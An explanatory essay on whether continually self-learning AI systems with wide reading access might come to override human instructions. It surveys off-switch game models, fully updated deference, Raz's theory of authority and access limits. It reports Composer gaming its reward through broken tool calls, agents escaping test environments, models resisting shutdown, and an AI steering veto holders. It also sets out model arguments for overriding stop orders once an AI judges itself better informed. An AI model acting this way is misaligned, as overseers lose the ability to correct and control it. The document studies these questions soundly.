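# Why a self-teaching AI with internet access might stop obeying people, and what limits on access can do about it

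## What the worry is and the terms it needs

A self-teaching AI system is one that changes its own knowledge, skills or behaviour, using experience or exercises it creates, without a person approving each lesson. Developers have practical reasons to build such systems, because the conditions of use never quite match those of training. The safety concern is that a system that keeps learning unsupervised, and can read much of what people have written, might come to put its own goals or judgments ahead of people's instructions. People who hold this concern often propose limits on access, such as having the system read less, do less online, or work on a narrower task.

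In popular accounts, the worry is that an AI superior to people will refuse to obey them. *AI Goes Rogue*, an undated article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the fear that software will awaken into sentience, improve its own code and "see no reason to be controlled by inferior minds". The article plays this fear down, calling the idea that general intelligence will emerge from machines that play games or solve linguistic puzzles "pure speculation" and advising readers that they have plenty of time to prepare. That reply addresses when such software might arrive, but not whether its superiority would lead it to disobey, which is the doubtful step. A machine could have no reason to obey and still have no motive to disobey, and one that follows instructions because it was trained to may never weigh reasons at all.

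Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has offered a counterexample of sorts. A baby controls its mother, and Fortune (2025) quoted him calling this "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The mother gives way because she cares about the baby, not because it outwits her, so Hinton wants developers to build something like maternal care into AI. In August 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and caused damage, he told reporters, among them Matt Egan of CNN, that people would not keep control by "just outthinking them". CNN (2026) quoted Ben Goertzel, founder of the AI company SingularityNET, as saying of the same incidents that the models were "amoral" and "just trying to complete their goals". If Goertzel is right, the agents escaped without considering whether they were smarter than people, and the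 popular account covers only one of several ways a machine could stop obeying people.

### The argument in steps

Sentience can drop out of the argument, since none of the steps depends on it:

1. The system keeps changing after people stop checking each lesson.
2. Wide reading access supplies material that bears on whether to follow instructions.
3. From this the system acquires a judgment, goal or habit that outranks instructions.
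4. It has the acting access to carry that out.
5. So people should limit its access or its scope.

Reading access is the information that can reach a system during training or while it works. Acting access is what the system can change outside itself, for example by sending messages, running code or using accounts. An assistant that can look up a bank's opening hours on the bank's website has reading access to that site. If it also has its owner's password and can pay bills, it has acting access. The two overlap slightly, since even a search query sends information out. Scope is the range of tasks that developers build a system for and permit it to do.

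A system can satisfy step 1 and still be far from step 3. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use an older scale of autonomy with three levels. At the lowest level, a system achieves objectives that others have set; at the middle level, it adapts to changes in its environment; at the top level, it develops its own objectives. They oppose any system at the top level that works without responsible human oversight. Continued learning puts a system at the middle level, and it would have to start developing its own objectives to reach the top.

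The conclusion also needs its own support. Even if the first four steps all hold, a limit is worth having only if it blocks the way the trouble actually arises and its drawbacks are less serious than the trouble.

### An early statement of the risk

In May 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out a version of the argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (Bengio 2023). He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool the experience of its copies and read the whole internet fairly quickly. Developers already know how to train systems towards goals, so if both hypotheses hold, someone could build an autonomous, goal-directed and superintelligent system. Unless its goals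 strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere, such a system would be "potentially rogue", by which Bengio means that it could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity.

Bengio claims only that people could build such a system. One objection is that such a system need not cause harm. He replies that nobody yet knows how to align these systems well enough, and that a large difference in power could amplify a slight misalignment. Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In one of his examples, a system told to fix climate change designs a virus to kill much of the human population, because its instructions were not clear enough about what counts as harm. Fixing the climate is the system's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and the killing is an instrumental goal, which it pursues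 as a means to something else.

In this account, reading the internet makes a system capable, but the motive to disobey comes from goals that people specify badly, subgoals the system forms in pursuing them, or a reward it discovers how to cheat. Hinton's remarks in Fortune (2023) are similar. He expected that systems might one day modify themselves by writing their own code, and that they would be good at manipulating people because of what they had learned. Step 2 goes further than either man by claiming that what a system reads can affect whether it follows instructions, and that claim needs separate evidence.

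An AI system can be rogue in Bengio's sense even if it is perfectly obedient. In the scenario he finds simplest to understand, a genocidal person builds or obtains a powerful system and tells it to destroy humanity, and it does. Ensuring obedience alone would not prevent this. Bengio's own technical proposals mostly restrict the ability of AI systems to act. He proposed limiting their agency, banning powerful systems that have autonomy (he suggested the abilities of GPT-4 as a threshold), and favoring systems that have a scientific understanding of the world but no agency. He acknowledged that the language models of 2023 had little or no agency, though a program called Auto-GPT had already shown how to turn them into goal-driven systems. AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task, called agents, are now ordinary commercial products.

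### How a system can teach itself

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Further training follows, often reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Both stages change the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds. The instructions, memory and tools the model works with are called its harness, and they can change while the weights stay fixed.

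The best-known historical case of self-teaching is self-play in a closed game. In 2017 Google's laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess, shogi or Go, played millions of games against itself and adjusted its weights towards the moves that led to wins. No person approved what it learned, and it came to play better than any human. But it satisfies only the first of the four premises. It poses no problem of obedience, because it read nothing, it could only make moves in the game, and the rules determined what counted as winning.

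Language models rarely have such a reliable way to check their answers, but in subjects such as mathematics a program can often do it, so a model can set its own exercises. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes methods such as STaR, in which a model generates solutions, filters them and trains on those that remain. In October 2026, Google Research presented a method that goes further, called the sleep framework. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model spends a scheduled offline phase moving what it picked up during use into its long-term weights. It then generates practice samples that mix knowledge from different domains, filters them and trains on the rest. People set the training rules, and the architecture stays fixed. The method is research, and Google has not announced a product that uses it.

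Weights can also keep changing through use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to extract lessons from a model's interactions with users and train them into its weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more direct method. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and a limited number of chances to run itself. They blocked the usual training machinery. The model used its own reasoning to choose new values for its weights, wrote them in, tested the result and decided whether to submit it. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%, on 490 problems it had not seen.

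That result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In five of the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew its edit, and smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made one that broke them. Every session started from the original weights, so edits did not carry over between sessions. The sandbox also blocked any code that used the network.

A system can also learn without changing its weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists memory, tools and workflow, along with the model itself, among the parts of an agent that can evolve. An agent that writes a note about a mistake and reads it before the next job has, in a practical sense, taught itself something.

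### What deployed systems do in late 2026

The weights of most deployed language models stop changing at release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, find that most deployed reinforcement-learning systems also stop learning at release, and argue that developers should abandon this practice because the world keeps changing.

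Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, retrains the tool's model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours. People designed the reward and the tests, but nobody could read billions of tokens in that time, let alone approve what the model learns from them.

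Composer learned behaviour that its developers had not intended. At first they discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. The engineers noticed this second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Calling either habit disobedience would be a stretch, but both show that a product can acquire unwanted behaviour between human inspections.

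Other firms offer tools for doing something similar. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory runs a platform that automatically retrains customers' open models on feedback from their work, though its founders insist that people must keep control of the process. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a feature called dreaming, which reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and rewrites the agent's memory before the next session. The feature was still a research preview when the company launched it in May. Customers can choose whether to review the changes first or let them through automatically.

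Step 1 is therefore true of a few products, and in a modest sense, since people still write the rewards and tests and can withdraw a bad version. Some researchers want to go much further. Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a page by the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

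### Obeying, deferring and accepting correction

In everyday speech, "disobedience" covers several kinds of conduct. Suppose a household robot is frying potatoes when its owner calls "Stop" from the next room.

Obedience is doing what an instruction says, for whatever reason. A robot that stops when a woman tells it to has obeyed. If it stops because it expects her judgment to be better than its own in this matter, for example because she may have smelled gas, it has also deferred to her. Deference means letting a person's judgment settle a question because one expects this to turn out better than acting on one's own. That expectation can change, and in some mathematical models deference weakens as the machine learns more about the person.

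A corrigible system does not resist correction, retraining or shutdown, whatever that estimate is and whatever it thinks best. The corrigible robot may warn its owner that the oil is hot and that dinner will spoil, but it then lets her press the switch. It stops even when it is confident that she has made a mistake, whereas a robot that merely defers would then have no reason to stop and would go on frying.

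Now suppose she tells the robot to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which would give off a poisonous gas. If the robot leaves the bottles on the shelf, it has refused the order, meaning that it has declined to carry it out. Overriding an order means acting against it or preventing its effect, as the robot would do if it relit the stove after she left the room, or if it had disabled its own off switch that morning. A corrigible robot may refuse many orders. But refusing a stop order is nearly the same as overriding it, because a machine that declines to stop carries on against its owner's will.

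### Whose instructions

The manufacturer's instructions count as well as the owner's. The manufacturer may have built the robot not to mix dangerous chemicals, in which case the robot is obeying the manufacturer when it refuses the owner. Commercial AI systems often work this way. Last Week in AI (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, along with biology requests that its safeguards flag. The user may not get the help they wanted, but the system is doing what its developer intended.

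The conflict can also go the other way. OpenAI used written instructions and reinforcement learning to keep ChatGPT from producing racist, insulting or violent speech. Bengio recounts that within months users had found "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that got around those restrictions. A jailbroken model obeys its user but breaks its developer's limit, so to interpret a report that an AI "disobeyed", readers need to know whose instruction it set aside. Step 3 concerns a system that acts on a goal of its own, against its user, its developer or both, without anyone asking it to.

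### Four routes to step 3

A system could come to rank something above its instructions in several ways. As it learns, its judgment might improve so much that it trusts its own view of what people need over theirs. It might pursue a goal, final or instrumental, that obedience would obstruct. Obeying a shutdown order, for example, would stop it from finishing almost any task. It might absorb attitudes from human writing, which contains many arguments for defiance and many characters, including machines, who disobey. Or repeated self-training that rewards results might gradually weaken habits of obedience that no test was measuring.

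A limit that blocks one of these routes may leave another open. Restricting what a system reads might reduce the attitudes it absorbs and withhold some of the knowledge it would need to form a rival judgment. It would probably do much less to prevent drift. Composer picked up its two bad habits from the way its developers scored its work, so restricting its reading would not have prevented either one.

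## How learning about people can make disobedience look better

A system can come to disobey people without having any goal of its own. Suppose a robot's only aim is to give its owner what she wants, which it learns from her orders. People sometimes give orders that work against their own wishes because they are hurried, confused or misinformed. Once the robot knows her wishes well enough to recognise such an order, it can serve her better by disobeying. Computer scientists have studied this situation with mathematical models since about 2016. In these models, learning can weaken obedience even when the robot works as designed, and the consequences are much worse when it misunderstands the person.

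### A robot that learns from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who supervises a robot. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something different. Both want the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot has to work that out from her orders.

Every action in the model has features, which are numbers that describe it. For a cooking robot, these might be a dish's cost, spiciness and cooking time. The person's preferences are a list of weights, written θ, with one weight for each feature. The reward for an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, so a person who likes spicy food has a positive weight on spiciness. The robot can see the features but not the weights.

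The person is "noisily rational", meaning she usually orders the best action but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, her orders are almost random. She also makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. With β = 2, she orders the better of two actions about 73% of the time if they are worth 4 and 2, and about 98% of the time if they are worth 10 and 2.

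Milli and colleagues then define two quantities. Obedience, O, is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra reward that the robot expects to earn by using its own judgment:

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A blindly obedient robot always does what the person orders, so it has O = 1 and Δ = 0. A robot can therefore have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

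The best possible robot in Theorem 1 averages over all the preferences the person might have, giving more weight to those that fit her past orders, and picks the action that does best on that average. Its advantage over a blindly obedient robot is never negative (Δ ≥ 0 at every step), and is zero throughout only if the two act identically. This is because blind obedience is one of the policies open to the robot, so its best policy cannot do worse.

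Theorem 2 covers the case where the robot's estimate of θ converges on the truth. Δ then approaches its maximum, which is the gap between the person's actual orders and perfect orders, and O approaches the probability that her order was the best one available. After enough learning, the robot follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action anyway.

According to Theorem 3, the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational. When a perfectly rational person gives an order, it rules out every set of preferences under which another action would have been better, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

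Milli and colleagues also simulated the process, with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2. They drew the weights and features at random and had the robot use maximum likelihood, a simpler method that picks the preferences under which the orders so far are most probable. The robot earned more than a blindly obedient one would have, and its advantage rose towards the maximum. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. More erratic people eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but this took longer because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

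The disobedience in these results benefits the person by her own standards, since the model measures benefit by her reward. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in the snow but should not let a child switch to manual mode by accident. The model leaves out moral and political reasons to obey someone who is mistaken. So far, it also assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues consider this almost certainly false in practice and recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

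### The off-switch game

Stop orders matter more than most orders because people rely on them when other safeguards have failed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can instead propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Its third option is to switch itself off. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is unsure how good the action would be for her.

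Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind both models, illustrates the game with an example that *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.

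Rob can also ask Alice. There is a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, in which case she approves and gains 30 on average. Otherwise she rejects the proposal, which corresponds to pressing the off switch, and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once. The difference is 0.4 × 20 = 8, because her veto prevents the 40% chance of a booking that would have left her 20 worse off on average.

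Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person is perfectly rational, deferring to her is never worse for the robot than acting alone, and it is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad for her. This holds even if the robot is very confident that the action is good. If the robot is completely certain, however, deferring is optimal only when the person never errs, and if it expects her to make mistakes, it will prefer to prevent them.

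### When asking stops paying

Russell's example assumes that Alice always answers correctly. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. She then approves only a fraction 1 − *e* of the good bookings, and she lets through a fraction *e* of the bad ones. Asking is now worth

18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*

This falls to 10, the value of booking at once, when *e* is 8/26, or about 0.31. Rob should therefore keep asking Alice even if she gets one answer in four wrong. At this stage Rob knows so little that a fairly unreliable answer is still useful.

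Now suppose that Rob reads Alice's old emails and hotel reviews and learns that the booking is worth between 20 and 40 to her. Booking at once is worth 30 on average. Asking first is also worth 30 if Alice never errs, because she would always approve, but it is worth only 30(1 − *e*) if she errs with probability *e*. Any chance of error therefore makes asking worse than booking at once. Alice is as reliable as before, but Rob now knows that the booking is good for her, so her answer can only change the outcome if she rejects it by mistake.

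Rob need not learn nearly that much for the margin to shrink. If the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between a loss of *L* and a gain of *G*, asking beats booking only while

*e* < *L*² / (*L*² + *G*²)

as long as booking looks worthwhile on average. The squares appear because a smaller possible loss makes a bad booking both less likely and less costly. If Rob learns only that the hotel cannot be worse than −10 for Alice, the error rate that Rob should tolerate drops from 31% to under 3%.

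| Value of the hotel to Alice | Booking at once | Asking, if Alice never errs | Asking is worse if her error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 60 | 25 | 25.7 | 2.7% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 20 to 40 | 30 | 30 | 0% |

The range from −10 to 90 is Neth's own example. With that range, Rob still thinks there is a one in ten chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, but an error rate just above 1% is enough to make Rob book without asking.

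Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a noisily rational person. They assume that the robot's belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot's incentive to defer is then

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to approve an action as its value to her rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgment, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were random. When learning shrinks σ towards zero, the benefit vanishes, but the expected loss remains if the robot expects the action to be good and the person might still stop it. The paper compares this to a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has the information to choose the right action and the toddler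 does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

In these two models the robot's uncertainty is a number that the researchers set. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have a machine-learning model form its beliefs from a person's choices, for example between risottos made with different amounts of butter. They too find that if the person is prone to error, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

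Learning can also make asking more attractive. Rob might discover that Alice has a reason to hate the hotel, or that she answers such questions more reliably than Rob had assumed. Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

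Neth distinguishes between learning from people and deferring to them. If Alice's error rate in his example is 2%, the expected value is about 39.7 when Rob defers to her answer. It is 40 when Rob can hear her answer and then choose freely, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. A system can therefore have good reason to listen to people but no reason to obey them.

Neth also questions whether an AI system would always choose to learn. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the correct rule. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, so a real system could at best approximate it. A system that gave extra weight to the worst case might also avoid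 information that could mislead it. Neth accepts that Rob might still defer most of the time, but he objects to Russell's hope of proving such machines safe, because one failure to defer could have irreversible effects.

### Facts the person does not have

A system with reading access also learns about the world, and it may learn relevant facts that its user does not know. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extend the off-switch game to cases where the person and the AI know different things in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that an AI can do better by not deferring, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

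In one example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is old or new. Each of the four combinations is equally likely:

| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the person cannot tell whether the code is old or new. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only when the code is new, because she can then infer from being asked that the code is new. However, the AI will sometimes run old code on version 2.0, a mistake she would have prevented if she had known all the facts.

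The obvious solution is for the AI to tell the person what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring to her is among the best policies. Conversely, if she can tell the AI everything she knows, or if the AI has already observed it all, never deferring is among the best policies. Giving either side only part of the other's information has less predictable effects, and in some cases an AI with less information defers less often. People's ability to follow an AI's explanations therefore matters as much as how much the AI has read.

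### The problem of fully updated deference

A system that defers only because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it is no longer uncertain. Critics of Russell's approach call this the problem of fully updated deference. They also argue that a system may have a reason to resist before it has learned anything, if it can foresee that it will learn later.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the standard example. An AI considers three equally likely descriptions of what people want. It starts to act on the first, and its programmers run for the off switch. The AI concludes that the first description is wrong, which leaves two. It could gamble on one of them, aim for a compromise, or shut down and let people pursue what they want themselves.

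Shutting down can be the best of these options. Suppose a compromise would achieve 50 out of 100 under either description, while people, who know which one is correct, would achieve 60 without the AI's help. The AI then does better by its own standards if it lets them switch it off, even though it is more capable than they are.

But the AI may also be able to avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which description is correct, and then act on that description itself. If it is more capable than people, it might achieve 90, and shutting down would no longer look attractive. It can reason this way before it has finished learning, as long as it expects to learn which description is correct.

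Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this weakness themselves. In their model, the person's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there are other sources, they wrote, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Wide reading access can supply such a source. In the hotel example, suppose Rob can read Alice's private messages and find out exactly what the hotel is worth to her. Reading them and booking only if she would like it is worth 18, however unreliable her answers are. Asking her is worth only 15.4 if she errs 10% of the time.

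None of this need harm Alice if Rob finds out what she really wants. The argument becomes alarming when the system has learned the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour, but not about whether to make the paperclips. When people try to switch it off, it asks them which colour they like, and once it has the answer it has no further use for them.

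Defenders of Russell's approach reply that the outcome is built into such examples. In Arbital's version, what people really want is not among the AI's three candidates, so no amount of evidence could lead the AI to it. If the AI gave the true preferences any probability above zero, learning would tend to move it towards them. An AI that had learned them and then declined to shut down, because it could do more for people by continuing, would be correct. On this view, the problem is a bad starting list, which any method of learning values can have, so fully updated deference is a weak argument against uncertainty about goals in particular.

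The reply is sound, but accepting it means giving up much of what made uncertainty attractive. Many researchers want AI systems to accept correction because they doubt that anyone can specify a learning procedure that leads to the right result. They hoped that uncertainty would protect people if the procedure went wrong. If the reply is correct, uncertainty protects people only while the system has more to learn, and after that they depend on the procedure having been right.

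There are still reasons for optimism. A system may not use up all the evidence for a long time, and research into human judgment might improve fast enough to keep the learning procedure adequate in the meantime. A system might also learn that people want to be able to correct it, which is a much narrower lesson and could be easier to get right than everything else they value.

In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that no further evidence would correct. Russell said that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones at the start. He added that an AI whose final picture of human preferences was off by 0.1% would probably still do far more for people than they could do unaided. Yudkowsky answered that an AI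 stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that, with any learning rule anyone now knows how to write, the AI's best guess at that point would be disastrously far from what people value.

Even a correct goal might leave people with less control than they expect. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers a system that treats its goal as settled and expects to gain nothing from being overruled. If its goal is human welfare, it has no reason to get rid of people. But it could still benefit from making them less likely to use their veto, for example by influencing the few who hold it, without necessarily reducing anyone's welfare. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such systems are, and accepts the off-switch result and its conditions for a system that is uncertain about its goal.

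### When the model of the person is wrong

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot has the wrong idea of what people care about. In one set of simulations, the robot's model lacked some of the features that mattered to the person, and in another it included extra features that did not matter to her.

The robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have. In some cases its autonomy advantage became negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. The robot with extra features obeyed more than it would have with a perfect model, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

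Suppose a kitchen robot's model covers cost, speed and taste, but not noise. Its owner has a sleeping baby and keeps ordering it to chop the vegetables by hand. The robot knows that a food processor is faster and that the soup will taste the same, so her orders look like mistakes. A robot that allowed for noise would probably understand them. One that also kept track of the colour of the chopping board would have a few more explanations to rule out, so it would keep assuming for longer that she had a good reason.

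If a person makes mistakes, a robot in these models tends to obey her less as it becomes more certain how much she cares about each thing. But it tends to obey more when it knows about more of the things she might care about. Reading a great deal of human writing could supply both kinds of knowledge, so the models do not imply that reading makes a system less obedient overall.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers errors in the robot's own code. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In one example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, in which case the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. A robot with this error always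 takes the risk, whatever the person orders. As a result, she loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which is enough to make the arrangement a net loss for her.

An off switch does not solve the problem, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. Programmers can restore a positive result by making the robot shut down automatically when someone tells it to, but the losses return if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Theorem 1 of Milli and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that the robot draws the right conclusions from the orders it hears.

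Milli and colleagues proposed a test for bad models. The robot obeys for a trial period, such as ten orders, and for each order checks whether any plausible preferences would make it the best choice. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, the test improved results for robots with missing features and did not harm the others. Carey replies that the test misses other errors. A robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one, would predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, nobody could stop the robot.

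*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a shutdown incentive that rests on uncertainty is "a feature" or "a bug", with Milli and colleagues on one side and Carey on the other. Both sides agree that a robot with a good model of people can help them by disobeying some orders, and that a robot with a bad model may disobey just as confidently. The robot cannot tell which kind of model it has. In Neth's related example, if Rob starts with a strange enough idea of what Alice likes, Rob will treat her honest refusal as a mistake and book the hotel anyway. Russell's approach was meant to spare designers from having to write down exactly what people want, but they would still have to choose sensible starting beliefs for the robot, which Neth presumes is equally hard.

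Carey concludes that the off switch should not depend on the rest of the system being correct. He wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates shutdown from the system's judgment about its task in a different way. It proves that no single reward can secure every standard criterion of corrigibility across a broad class of situations, and proposes several rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the safety rewards decide before the task reward is considered. A robot built this way would accept a stop order even if it was sure the person had made a mistake.

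### How far this applies to language models

These results all describe an agent that assigns explicit probabilities to what a person might want and picks the action with the best expected result for her. Language models may not work this way. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most of them, obviously corresponds to such a rule, and Astral Codex Ten observes that their training has no natural place for a developer to insert uncertainty about a person's goals. Russell replied that future systems might combine this kind of training with parts that people program directly, as AlphaZero combined a trained network with a conventional search through possible moves.

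The models also simplify people by giving Alice stable preferences and mistakes that follow a known pattern. Real people change their minds, want things without wanting the consequences, and make the same mistake repeatedly. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational. In the models, only one person gives orders, whereas a commercial language model takes instructions from both a developer and a user.

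Most of the models include no penalty for asking. But when an agent works for hours while its user is asleep or in meetings, every question causes a delay. In Neth's example, asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth only 0.5 more than booking at once, so the agent would have enough reason not to ask if the delay made her worse off by more than 0.5. This is one way the models probably make deference look easier than it is.

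The robots in these models learn what a person wants as they go, but the weights of most deployed language models stay fixed. An assistant that keeps notes on its user is more like Rob, since it can build a detailed picture of one person over many months. Cursor's Composer is less clearly like Rob, because retraining it on reward signals may never produce anything like an estimate of what a user wants.

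Some language models resist shutdown in experiments. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro violated basic requirements for safe shutdown. This behaviour does not show whether a model weighed its own judgment against a person's, because training that rewards finished tasks could also produce it. Likewise, a model that obeys a stop order may do so out of trained habit, and learning more about its user would then give it no new reason to disobey.

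## Whether knowing more than people removes the reasons to obey them

In the off-switch models, an order matters only as evidence of what a person wants, so the robot has no reason to obey it once it has better evidence. People usually think orders can bind for other reasons too. A referee's decision counts even when a player had the better view, and a tenant who knows more about boilers than her landlord still needs his permission to replace one. If some orders deserve obedience for reasons like these, a system could learn far more than people know and still have good reason to obey them. It might not act on that reason, but developers now write such reasons down and use them in training, so it matters whether the reasons are good.

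### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when one person's directive binds another. In one of his examples, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. She should decide it on the reasons that already apply to them, such as what they agreed and who has paid. They should then act on her decision and stop arguing the merits, because otherwise there was no point in asking her.

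Under Raz's general test, the normal justification thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting her directives than by deciding for himself. A patient with an infection has reason to get well. If he is more likely to recover on the dose his doctor orders than on one he picks himself, her order binds him. It also replaces his own hunch about the dose, so he should not weigh the two against each other.

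Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI system which dose of a drug to recommend, and the system has read every trial of that drug. The system would serve patients better by relying on its own analysis, so the manager's order does not seem to bind it under Raz's test. Raz accepted this result for people, writing that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. If a self-teaching system became the better judge in one field after another, human authority over it would shrink by the same test.

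The test excuses the system from obeying in fewer cases than it seems to. It applies only if the system would in fact do better alone, and the system's own judgment of that may be wrong. Expertise about drugs also doesn't reveal whether a particular patient would rather put up with pain or drowsiness. And some directives settle matters that have no right answer beforehand, such as which side of the road to drive on. A dozen delivery robots with excellent judgment will still block one another in a corridor unless they all follow one plan.

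Even where the manager's order does not bind the system, the system gains no right to give patients a different dose without her knowledge. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund replies to experts who would like to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Raz later limited authority to matters where acting on the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, so an AI does not pass his test merely because people could often do better by following its directives.

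### Reasons that do not depend on knowing more

A competent adult may refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right that it would help. Knowing more gives the surgeon a reason to explain the benefits, but not the right to operate against the patient's wishes. The same would be true of an AI that knew more than the surgeon. But a person's right to decide is a reason to obey them only about their own affairs, so it cannot support an order to harm a neighbour.

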